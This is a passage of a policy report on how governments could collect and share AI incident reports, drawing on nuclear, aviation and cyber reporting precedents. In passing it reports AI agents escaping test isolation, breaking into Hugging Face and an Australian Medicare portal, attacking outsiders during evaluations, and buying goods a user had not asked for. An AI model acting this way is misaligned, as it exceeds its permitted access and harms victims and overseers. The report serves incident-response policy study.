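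### Three other channels

Citizens, neighbouring governments and power companies need different information from the experts who read the IRS, and each group has its own channel.

| Channel | Who sends | Who receives | Intended speed | What obliges the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | National coordinators | Authorised experts | One to three months | A general treaty duty to share experience |
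| INES severity scale | National officials | The public and the media | 24 hours | Nothing binding |
| Early Notification Convention | Governments | Countries at risk and the IAEA | Immediately | A treaty |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators | Power companies | Other power companies | Varies | Membership |

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the NEA developed in 1990, gives the public a single number for how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated 7. Officials aim to publish a rating within 24 hours, but the NEA found that it takes much longer, especially for the final rating. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to 7 only a month later.

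INES can also rate events that hurt nobody. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. No radiation escaped, but the event was rated level 3 because so little was left to prevent an accident. A similar scale for AI could give a high rating to hundreds of agents escaping their isolation, even before they had attacked anyone.

Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention in September 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster that April. The Soviet government had announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. The convention requires a country to notify others immediately of an accident if the radiation may cross a border and endanger people there. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and other facts that help its neighbours protect themselves. The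 duty covers only emergencies, so it would not have applied to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

Power companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, also in response to Chernobyl. Its members exchange many reports and receive detailed recommendations from WANO each year. Regulators cannot read any of this, although WANO's experts sometimes describe general trends at international meetings. Plant operators can usually read both WANO's reports and those in the IRS, so they may know more about problems abroad than the officials who supervise them. This is a drawback, but companies may be franker with each other when regulators are excluded.

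### Known weaknesses

In 2006 a group of regulators reviewed the international systems, and the NEA reprinted their conclusions unchanged in 2015. Some of their criticisms may be out of date because the IAEA has improved the IRS website and published new *IRS Guidelines* (2022).

Some countries reported only their most serious events, while others also reported minor ones. The NRC files about 20 reports a year, roughly a quarter of the total, which is close to the American share of the world's reactors. More than 30 other countries file the remaining 60 or so, an average of fewer than two each. A low number does not prove that a country is hiding anything, because a country with one well-run plant may have little to report.

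Reports were often late, partly because of translation and a lack of staff. The NEA said in 2015 that full reports and studies of particular topics normally take at least a year. The database was also unsuitable for tracking trends.

The reviewers' more basic complaint was that countries rarely followed up. A report might list the repairs planned at one plant, but countries seldom reported whether the repairs had worked, and the system had no information on whether similar plants had made the same changes. There were also signs that national officials set aside reports about other types of reactor, even if the lesson was general. An AI developer could easily set aside a report about a competitor's model in the same way, even if the fault lay in testing software that both companies used.

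NEA and IAEA found that countries were still reporting events in 2015 to 2017 that resembled those of earlier years, which suggests that plants had not always acted on earlier reports. This matters because smaller events nearly always come before a serious nuclear accident, according to IAEA's *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008).

The NEA and the IAEA credit shared experience with many improvements to equipment and training, but plants also became safer for other reasons, so none of this shows how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

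### Would it work for AI?

The IRS is a better model for AI than VigiBase in one respect, because it receives only 80 detailed reports a year and experts can read every one. They can identify a problem such as a faulty valve control circuit without thousands of cases. A clearinghouse for a handful of AI developers could work the same way.

Competition is a bigger obstacle to sharing incident reports in AI than in nuclear power. A power company in Finland loses nothing if a Korean plant runs more safely, and it may lose a great deal if that plant has an accident, because the public and politicians can turn against nuclear power everywhere. Germany closed eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident. AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide, and a competitor might learn how a company trains its agents from an honest account of how one escaped. Developers share some interest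 in safety, since one company's accident can bring stricter rules for all of them. That interest is probably weaker than in the nuclear industry, at least until an AI accident is bad enough to threaten every developer's business.

Nuclear coordinators can also choose from incidents that plants must already report to a regulator. A British coordinator for AI would have no such reports to choose from, and California's law does not list foreign or international bodies among those that may receive developers' reports. AI developers do not need a licence that a government could take away, and no treaty like the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges countries to exchange what they learn from AI incidents. The regulators who reviewed the nuclear systems considered good national reporting a precondition for international exchange. If they are right, an international AI database would stay nearly empty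 until more countries had their own reporting laws.

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have little to report about how models fail. The OECD's guidelines let countries without reactors join as observers and receive reports if they promised to contribute once they had a reactor. Countries without a frontier developer could contribute to an AI clearinghouse from the start, because AI incidents may have victims there. Australia had no part in building the agent that broke into its Medicare portal, but it could have described the intrusion once it knew about it. The NEA's secretariat could also ask a country about an incident it had heard of elsewhere. An AI body with the same right could have asked the United States about the German wiki.

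A duty to notify other countries, like the one in the 1986 convention, would have helped Australia less. The US government could not have warned Australia about Medicare in June 2026 if OpenAI had not yet found the breach. Alarms in Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl without Soviet cooperation, but an AI agent that quietly copies files may leave no sign outside a company's logs.

The nuclear reporting timetable is also slow for AI incidents. Under the original nuclear guidelines, a short report about OpenAI's message board would have been due in late June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The detailed report would have been due in late August, when OpenAI was already publishing its own.

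## Proposals for governments to pool AI incident reports

Governments could pool what they know about AI incidents in four ways. One government could urgently notify another that an AI system may be harming people or computers there. National bodies could exchange confidential reports about why systems fail. They could also send short, standard entries to a shared statistical database. The countries involved in a serious case could investigate it together.

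| Kind of pooling | What governments share | Who needs it | Speed | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent notification | A short warning | The affected country | Hours | The 1986 nuclear accident convention |
| Confidential exchange | Causes and lessons | National bodies and their experts | Weeks | The nuclear reporting system |
| Shared database | Coded entries | Analysts looking for patterns | Months | VigiBase |
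| Joint investigation | Logs, witnesses and investigators | Countries involved in one case | Months or more | Air accident inquiries |

A country could reasonably join one of these arrangements without the others. A warning can be two sentences long and requires little trust, while a joint investigation requires letting foreigners read a company's logs. Different incidents also call for different kinds of pooling. In June 2026 there was nobody to warn about OpenAI's message board, because the agents had not yet attacked anyone, but a confidential report could have helped other countries' experts. In the Medicare breach, Australia needed a warning first and an explanation later.

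Air accident investigations are the best precedent for countries investigating AI incidents together. Under international aviation rules, the country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative with technical advisers. China led the inquiry into the crash of a Boeing 737 in March 2022 that killed 132 people, and American investigators helped read the flight recorders. Three years later, China had not published a final report. Rival countries can evidently work on the same evidence, but others may not learn from it.

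### Which international body could do it

An existing network of AI safety institutes is the obvious place for governments to exchange confidential reports. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, but not China. When the founders agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate, the British government said the work would include monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. The network has since focused on methods for testing models, and in December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

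The institutes' staff would understand each other's reports, but most of the institutes have few to exchange. Neither the British nor the American institute can require companies to report anything, whereas companies must by law report to the EU's AI Office. At first, therefore, Europe would supply most of the company filings in an exchange.

The OECD is better suited to running a statistical database. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. Government reports in that format would add incidents that the OECD's news monitor misses because the press never covered them. But China and most other countries where an AI system might do harm are not OECD members.

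Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations. In December 2023 its advisory body on AI listed reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses among the tasks of international governance, and suggested borrowing from the IAEA's safety reporting and the WHO's disease surveillance. The body's final report in 2024 proposed waiting until the risks had grown more serious before creating a stronger institution with powers to monitor and verify.

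People who want "an IAEA for AI" usually mean an agency with inspectors. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. In September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain capabilities. The IAEA also has a voluntary incident reporting system, which is separate from its inspections of nuclear material. Governments could copy that system for AI much sooner than they could agree on inspections.

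Some proposals set a reporting deadline but leave open who would run the system. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, recommended global coordination and reporting incidents within 72 hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026).

### The US-China channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He excluded export controls on computer chips from the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the system would cover incidents that threaten national security.

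Five days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.) China's State Council confirmed this the next day in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The two governments also planned talks on AI for November. Separately, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

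Neither statement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as a plan, now for rapid warnings about serious incidents. Such a channel would not require either government to explain what had gone wrong.

A one-page plan, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, is more detailed. Each government would report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

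- killed or seriously harmed more than one person;
- caused economic losses above $200,000;
- seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour.

The report would go through existing secure contact points within 48 hours of the incident. It would describe the model, the failure and its effects, whether anyone had contained it, and the planned follow-up. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports. The system would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, on the premise that neither government would trust anything stricter. Its main purpose is to stop an accident from escalating, since a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid may assume that somebody sent it deliberately.

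The weakest part of the plan is the 48-hour deadline, which runs from the time of the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so the US government could not have met the deadline. It would be more realistic to start the 48 hours when the government learns of the incident. The thresholds are also low for a diplomatic channel. The US government would have to notify the Chinese government if a self-driving taxi seriously injured two people in Phoenix.

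Developers could judge the technical evidence, but they would be reading about their competitors' failures and would have no special skill in judging whether a foreign government had planned an attack. The working group would need diplomats and security officials too. The plan suggests two contacts, the US AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI) and the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research institutions. Neither can compel a company to provide the facts.

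A voluntary system lets a government withhold reports of the incidents that would most alarm the other country. The best defense of a voluntary system is that a compulsory one would have the same problem, because neither country could enforce it against the other.

An emergency line also works only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, titled its analysis of the AI channel *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Exchanging reports on minor incidents every month would let officials practise talking to each other before they had to discuss a serious one.

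### What other governments have agreed

Governments' agreements in 2025 created forums for discussing AI but no system for exchanging incident reports. In August of that year, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. Neither is responsible for collecting incident reports from governments.

The leaders' call of September 2026 went further by asking governments and regional organisations to develop "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", but it does not specify what they would share or with whom. Neither the United States nor China was among its original signatories.

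Ireland hosted an international summit on AI in Dublin on 14 October. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said at the summit that hacking and "rogue AI" incidents undermined trust in AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind called the recent incidents early warning shots, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). The summit's declaration included pledges to "reduce critical dependencies" and help European organisations keep control of their data. Kitson (2026) notes in *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* that Italy and Spain did not sign it. European leaders were still considering an exchange of incident reports a month later, so delegates do not seem to have agreed on one at the summit, if they discussed it.

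Nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* in Paris on 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The countries included France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and described rapid alerts as essential.

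The declaration's more specific language is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and of promptly sharing information about serious cyber incidents, control incidents and "precursor signals" of serious harm. "Precursor signals" could include near misses such as the message board. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. They did agree to create a public repository, but it is meant for safety test results. The declaration also gives the network of AI institutes a role in comparing evaluations, but does not mention exchanging incident reports.

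By mid-November, neither the US-China talks nor the Paris process had produced a working system. EU members can alert one another under EU rules, and cyber agencies in many countries exchange warnings about intrusions, but neither arrangement is a worldwide exchange for AI incidents.

### What each country could contribute

A pool would be only as good as the reports that national governments could legally put into it.

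| Jurisdiction | What it could contribute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reports that companies make to federal agencies, and intrusions that its cyber agencies detect | No general federal duty to report; California's law does not name foreign governments among the recipients |
| EU | Developers' reports of serious incidents, including causes | Needs confidentiality arrangements with the receiving country |
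| China | Reports of cyber incidents from the organisations affected | Little on near misses or harm abroad |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute's test findings and the logs of its own incident | No mandatory AI incident reports |
| Australia | The victim's side of the Medicare breach | No reporting law before 2027 |

The EU has the clearest legal route for sharing incident reports with other governments. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an arrangement that adequately protects it. Canada could therefore receive a report about an American model from the EU sooner than from the US government.

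Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to stop illegal content when they find it, correct the model and report the content to the authorities. Illegal content includes forbidden speech as well as fraud, so many of these reports would be of little use to an international safety body.

China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to organisations that run networks in China, and they cover harm from attacks, software flaws and faults. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident that China classifies as "relatively major" or worse, and most other organisations have four. Both deadlines are far shorter than California's 15 days. An incident is at least "relatively major" if, for example, it causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) or exposes the personal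 data of more than a million people. The organisation must also send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital might well have to report it the same morning. But a Chinese developer whose agent escaped from a test and damaged a foreign company might have nothing to report under these rules, because its own network might suffer no qualifying harm. China could therefore offer good information about attacks on Chinese networks, but much less about how Chinese models fail. American state laws have the opposite bias because they require reports from developers, not victims. The two kinds of report would complement each other well if the governments were willing to match them.

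### One incident in three countries

Suppose a Californian company trains a model, and an online pharmacy rents servers in Ireland to run an agent based on it. The pharmacy asks the agent to compare medicine prices. The agent breaks into the computers of Kenya's public health insurer and overwrites payment records. Hospitals go unpaid for two days and the repairs cost $3 million, but nobody is hurt and staff restore the records from a backup.

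1. **Monday:** The insurer notices the damage. Kenya's cybercrime law gives it 24 hours to tell a national committee. Neither of them knows that an AI agent is responsible.
2. **Tuesday:** Kenyan officials trace the traffic to a server in Ireland and ask the Irish cyber agency for help. The agency would probably agree, since national cyber teams do this for one another all the time, but no AI treaty requires it to.
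3. **Wednesday:** The hosting company identifies the pharmacy as its customer. The host's own service has worked normally, so it may have nothing to report under EU cybersecurity rules. The pharmacy turns off the agent and complains to the developer. The AI Act's reporting rules do not require the pharmacy to tell Kenya.
4. **Thursday:** The developer reads the agent's logs and realises what happened. The damage is far below California's thresholds. If the developer sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach. If it has not signed, it could argue that the disruption was reversible and that no other listed harm occurred.
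5. **The following Tuesday:** The AI Office receives a report with a first account of the cause. It has no duty to tell Kenya, and it may share the confidential parts only if the two sides have a suitable arrangement.

The US government may never hear about the incident from the developer, and would have no specific duty to warn Kenya if it did. Kenya has the strongest interest in the facts but the weakest legal claim to them. The pharmacy or the developer might volunteer them, but the pharmacy may fear a lawsuit.

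Under a notification agreement, Ireland would have to tell Kenya on Wednesday that an AI agent was involved, and name the developer. In a joint investigation modelled on those in aviation, Kenya would lead, Ireland would secure the server's records and the United States would make sure the developer kept its logs. The United States' role matters most, because neither Kenya nor Ireland could easily force a Californian company to preserve evidence. Other countries would need only a confidential report on how the agent got in, and the shared database would need only one coded entry.

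### Obstacles and possible answers

Governments will not describe failures of military AI to their rivals, but some of the incidents most likely to cause a war would be military. They could still send a warning without describing the system. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war, and neither had to explain how its weapons worked. A government could similarly say that an AI agent had escaped, which foreign systems it might reach and how to block it. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe that the escape was an accident, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would have a strong reason to claim the same thing.

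Commercial rivalry is harder to separate from safety, because a detailed incident report could show a competitor what a model can do. It could also show an intelligence service how to break into a system. Lim and Kok list mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the difficulties between the United States and China, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries' positions on AI as moving apart. Chinese rules in force since 2021 add a legal obstacle by requiring makers of network products to report software flaws to the government within two days and restricting the sending of undisclosed flaws abroad. The experts Lim and Kok cite still see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Rivals could exchange warnings but share the technical causes only with countries they already trust.

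Sharing reports may also conflict with promises of confidentiality. A company that has reported to California in confidence may object if its report reaches the Chinese government, or even the European Union. Cybersecurity agencies already label documents to show how widely recipients may share them, and an AI reporting form could ask the company to choose a label. Most companies would probably choose the most restrictive one. A government could then share a summary without the company's name, although readers could often guess it. But an affected country should receive enough detail to protect itself, whether or not the company agrees.

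Free-riding is less serious than it sounds. When a country reads reports without filing any, other countries can still use them, and its own hospitals become safer. Most such countries have no frontier developer, though they can still report harm to their own people. The case for requiring contributions is stronger for countries that do have developers. If China or the United States could read everything and file nothing, companies elsewhere would be educating their competitors. Under a fair rule, every country would receive urgent warnings, but only countries that file reports or have none to file would receive full reports.

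Countries also define incidents differently. The Kenyan case would be far too small to count as an incident in California, but it would meet the bilateral proposal's financial threshold 15 times over. It would exceed China's threshold of 5 million yuan if it happened there, and it could be disputed whether it met the EU's definition. If each country sent only what its own law required, differences between countries' reports in the shared database would mostly reflect differences between their laws.

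Governments could take years to agree on one legal definition of an AI incident, but they could agree much sooner on which facts to record, such as the number of people hurt, the money lost, how long a service was down and whether anyone had instructed the AI agent. Analysts could then apply the same threshold to every country's entries. This would make the reports comparable, but it would not recover reports that were never filed because no law required them. A country with a low reporting threshold would still appear to have more small incidents than its neighbours, so the database should publish each country's reporting rule beside its total.

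## Objections to central government collection

The case for having one government body collect AI incident reports rests on four premises:

1. Failures recur across companies, so one company's accident can teach another.
2. No company or newspaper sees enough failures to notice the pattern.
3. A government body can obtain reports that nobody else can.
4. What that body learns will reach people who can act on it.

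The case for central collection fails if the agency doesn't pass on what it learns from reports. The US nuclear regulator had a report of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse nearly a year and a half before the same fault contributed to the meltdown at Three Mile Island, but the report didn't prevent the accident because nobody passed on the lesson.

### Whether failures recur across companies

Matias and Zhang note that in the summer of 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, developers found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Agents had also used open internet connections to attack outsiders in tests of Anthropic's models and at the UK's AI Security Institute.

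Many AI incidents have almost nothing in common. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives three examples: a recognition system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide, and face-swapping software that got past a financial identity check. Engineers who fixed one would learn nothing about the other two.

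McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, still wants a shared record, because without one every product team would have to start without lessons from earlier incidents. Incidents only need to be comparable within a type of system. Drug regulators pool reports of rashes and heart attacks without expecting them to have the same cause. A clearinghouse would have to sort incidents by type before comparing them, and a single national count of "AI incidents" would mean very little.

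### Whether somebody else already sees the pattern

*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) cites Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database, as saying that the government typically learns about AI failures from the news. It also reports that incidents in the OECD's database rose by almost 50 per cent between April and October 2025. That database counts news stories, so the rise could reflect more AI failures or more reporting about them.

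One objection is that independent databases already collect and publish incident reports, and that a government system would displace them. Donors might stop paying for a non-profit database once an agency had a budget for the same task. People who now send their evidence to a public database might send it to the agency instead, which would keep it confidential. The public could then know less about AI incidents than it does now.

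Government collection could displace independent incident databases. McGregor, who designed one of them, would still welcome it. He intended his database to be one part of a system in which companies and governments would also collect and share incidents, but after eight years, he writes, that system "has not materialized in the way we hoped". Displacement is still a risk if an agency publishes only as much as California's law requires, one anonymised summary a year. The risk would be much smaller if the agency released its non-confidential entries in a form that the independent databases could copy.

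Matias and Zhang argue that a government that hears only from frontier developers will miss patterns of small failures. Meta's AI agent system, Muse, was released in September 2026 and quickly reached more than four million users. Companies also increasingly use AI in healthcare and to protect children online. Most failures in these uses will be too small to fall under laws like California's. Bloomberg Government mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. Nobody would report one such purchase, but 10,000 of them would be a serious fault.

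Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a sweeping database would burden companies and gather information of little use. He prefers a focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. Jeanmarie's compromise would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and leave near misses and operational failures to voluntary reporting. The voluntary reports would depend on people taking the time to file them, so the form would have to be very short.

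### Whether a government can obtain the reports

Unlike a newspaper or non-profit, a government can legally require companies to report incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for better requirements on sharing information.

McGregor thinks the political obstacles are harder to overcome than the legal ones. Governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades without much opposition, because most people accept that everyone benefits. But a government list of harms could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, so he advises governments to start with AI security incidents and add other kinds of incidents later.

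He also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill from June 2026 that would define terms such as "accident", "hazard" and "misuse" and open a path to federal reporting, which would be voluntary at first. Congress may accept only a voluntary start, but that would give up, for now, the government's power to require reports, which a non-profit lacks.

### Duplicate filing and the delayed cyber rule

U.S. companies already report cyber incidents to many agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 45 active requirements at 22 federal agencies in 2023 and expected seven more, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 48 regulations from 27 agencies. Fifteen of the regulations apply to financial services.

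GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) calls these 48 rules potentially duplicative. No single company has to obey all of them, and GAO did not measure how many companies report the same incident twice. But companies told GAO that reporting to several agencies leaves them less time to deal with the incident.

Congress tried to harmonise existing reporting rules through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which set up a council for that purpose. Once the act's own rules take effect, companies in critical sectors will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to CISA, the civilian cyber agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

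| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law |
| September 2023 | DHS, informed by the council, makes eight recommendations, including common definitions and deadlines |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a proposed rule |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule |
| March 2026 | CISA cancels meetings with industry because its funding has lapsed |
| May 2026 | DHS has still not reported what it has done about the eight recommendations |
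| 1 October 2026 | The final rule goes to the White House for review |

Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still pending on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the act had not produced any compulsory reports from private companies.

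Part of the delay comes from objections that would also apply to AI. Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026) lists fears that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents and that CISA would gather sensitive information from companies that had just suffered an attack.

Supporters can reply that one report could serve several agencies. CISA has said it intends to explore this with financial companies. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rules to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Outsiders could not check his claim in October because the government had not released the text, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber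 Incident Reporting Rules*.

Companies file duplicate reports because many bodies collect them, so a central body would reduce duplication only if it replaced some of the others. CIRCIA would add another cyber incident reporting rule to the existing 48, and an AI clearinghouse could easily become one more office that companies have to report to. Few AI reporting laws exist yet, and California's already allows a federal standard to replace its own. Governments could therefore agree on a common form far more easily now than after 27 agencies have each written one.

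The delay is harder to answer than the duplication. A government can have the power to demand reports and receive none for years.

### The breach of CISA's chemical-security tool

Between 23 and 26 January 2024, somebody broke into a CISA system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Companies had used it to tell the government which dangerous chemicals they held, how they stored them and how they guarded their sites. They had also submitted the names, birth dates and sometimes passport numbers of people the government then checked for links to terrorism.

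The intruder got in through an Ivanti remote-access device and installed a hidden program for running commands. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices.

CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports no evidence that the intruder got beyond the Ivanti device or took any data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. The intrusion still counted as a major incident under federal law because it put so many people's data at risk.

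CISA (2024) notified the companies in June, almost five months after the break-in, that the files at risk dated from 2007 to 2023. It could not warn the people it had vetted because it had never collected their addresses, so it asked the companies to tell them, voluntarily and without payment.

Critics of a central store of AI incident reports can fairly argue that if the agency that teaches others about security had this trouble, a new state office will have more. The store would also be a bigger target than any one company's files. Companies that expect a leak will leave information out of their reports, which weakens the claim that a government can obtain what others cannot.

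The best answer to the risk of theft is to store less data. A thief can learn more from sixteen years of site plans than from one year's. If a clearinghouse deletes the sender's name after asking its follow-up questions, as NASA does with pilots' reports, a thief cannot steal the name. Developers could also keep the logs themselves and let officials inspect them, although an investigator would then have to trust that nobody had altered them.

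### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government might also use incident reports to punish a company it dislikes. Critics could cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

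The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

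The dispute was about contract terms, not incident reports. But a company in Anthropic's position might hesitate to send the same government a candid list of the times its models had escaped control, since the list would support the claim that the models were a risk. Emil Michael, the official in charge of designing the federal reporting process, is also a Pentagon under secretary.

Anthropic's next step counts somewhat against the objection. On 8 October, 13 days after losing in the appeals court, it told the State Department about the false visa applications. But those forms were already in a government system, where officials might have found them anyway. Its handling of a near miss that nobody outside the company could see would be a better test of its candour.

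Congress could forbid agencies from using incident reports in contract decisions and give the reports to a body outside the Pentagon's control. A government determined to punish a company may not need its incident reports, though they would make punishing it easier. After two courts reached opposite results in closely related cases, a cautious company would probably want the ban written into the statute rather than promised by an agency.

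### Secrecy and capture by industry

Even a body that obtains every report does little good if it doesn't share the lessons. Confidentiality encourages companies to report, but it also keeps hospitals, researchers and voters from learning what happened. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations hide security breaches, the hackers are the only ones who know. His point about companies would also apply to an agency that kept the reports it received to itself.

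Secrecy also makes capture by industry harder to notice. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to accept its account of an incident, and outsiders cannot check that account if they never see the report.

Defenders of government collection can say that victims and other developers need warnings most urgently, and that an agency can warn them privately. They can also argue that careful companies gain from publication. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible company for the harm that the least responsible one does. That gives some developers a reason to oppose secrecy, though probably not the ones with the worst records.

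A warning can also reach the right people without preventing another attack. OpenAI publicly admitted the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. The British institute's agents began their own attack four days later, over an internet connection its staff had chosen to leave open.

### Reports that nobody investigates

Slides from a NIST workshop warn governments not to assume that a duty to report can substitute for a response. A company can meet its deadline with a short notice, and an official can file it without anyone finding out why the agent misbehaved. The slides also advise against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

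Zaheed Kara makes the fullest version of this objection in GovAI's brief of September 2026. He argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the industry becomes safer as a result. He does not conclude that governments should stop collecting reports. His seven recommendations are to:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
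2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours that encourage candid, early reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

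Extending the reporting duty to near misses and evaluations would probably have made OpenAI report the message board, which existing rules did not clearly require. Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which could describe its attacker on 16 July but not name it. Rules on preserving data matter because an AI agent leaves no physical evidence, so if a company deletes the transcripts after 30 days, an investigator who arrives on day 40 has little to study.

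The follow-up in the last recommendation is what reviewers found missing from the international nuclear system, where countries seldom reported whether repairs had worked.

Some of these measures would make the problem worse if governments adopted them without the others. Near misses may greatly outnumber harmful events, so a duty to report them would overwhelm a small office. Independent investigations are the most expensive of these measures, and their number would depend on what counts as "sufficiently serious". To appear active, a legislature could pass the reporting duties without funding investigators.

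### How the alternatives compare

Governments could leave reports with several agencies that share them, let an independent non-profit collect them, or rely on developers to tell one another about incidents. Each option avoids some of the objections but faces others.

| Objection | Federated agencies | Independent non-profit | Industry exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate filing | Worst, unless they share one form | Slight, since nobody has to file | Slight |
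| Theft | Smaller stores, but more of them | Little to steal if its entries are public | A rich target |
| Use against a disfavoured company | Harder, though one agency could still do it | Unlikely | Rivals might misuse reports |
| Secrecy and capture | Varies by agency | Open, but dependent on donors | Most exposed |
| Displacing public databases | Some risk | None | Little, since it publishes so little |
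| Missing ordinary harms | Less likely, if agencies in each field take part | Catches those that become public | Very likely |
| No investigation | Likely when a case crosses several fields | Likely, since it cannot demand logs | Depends on members' goodwill |

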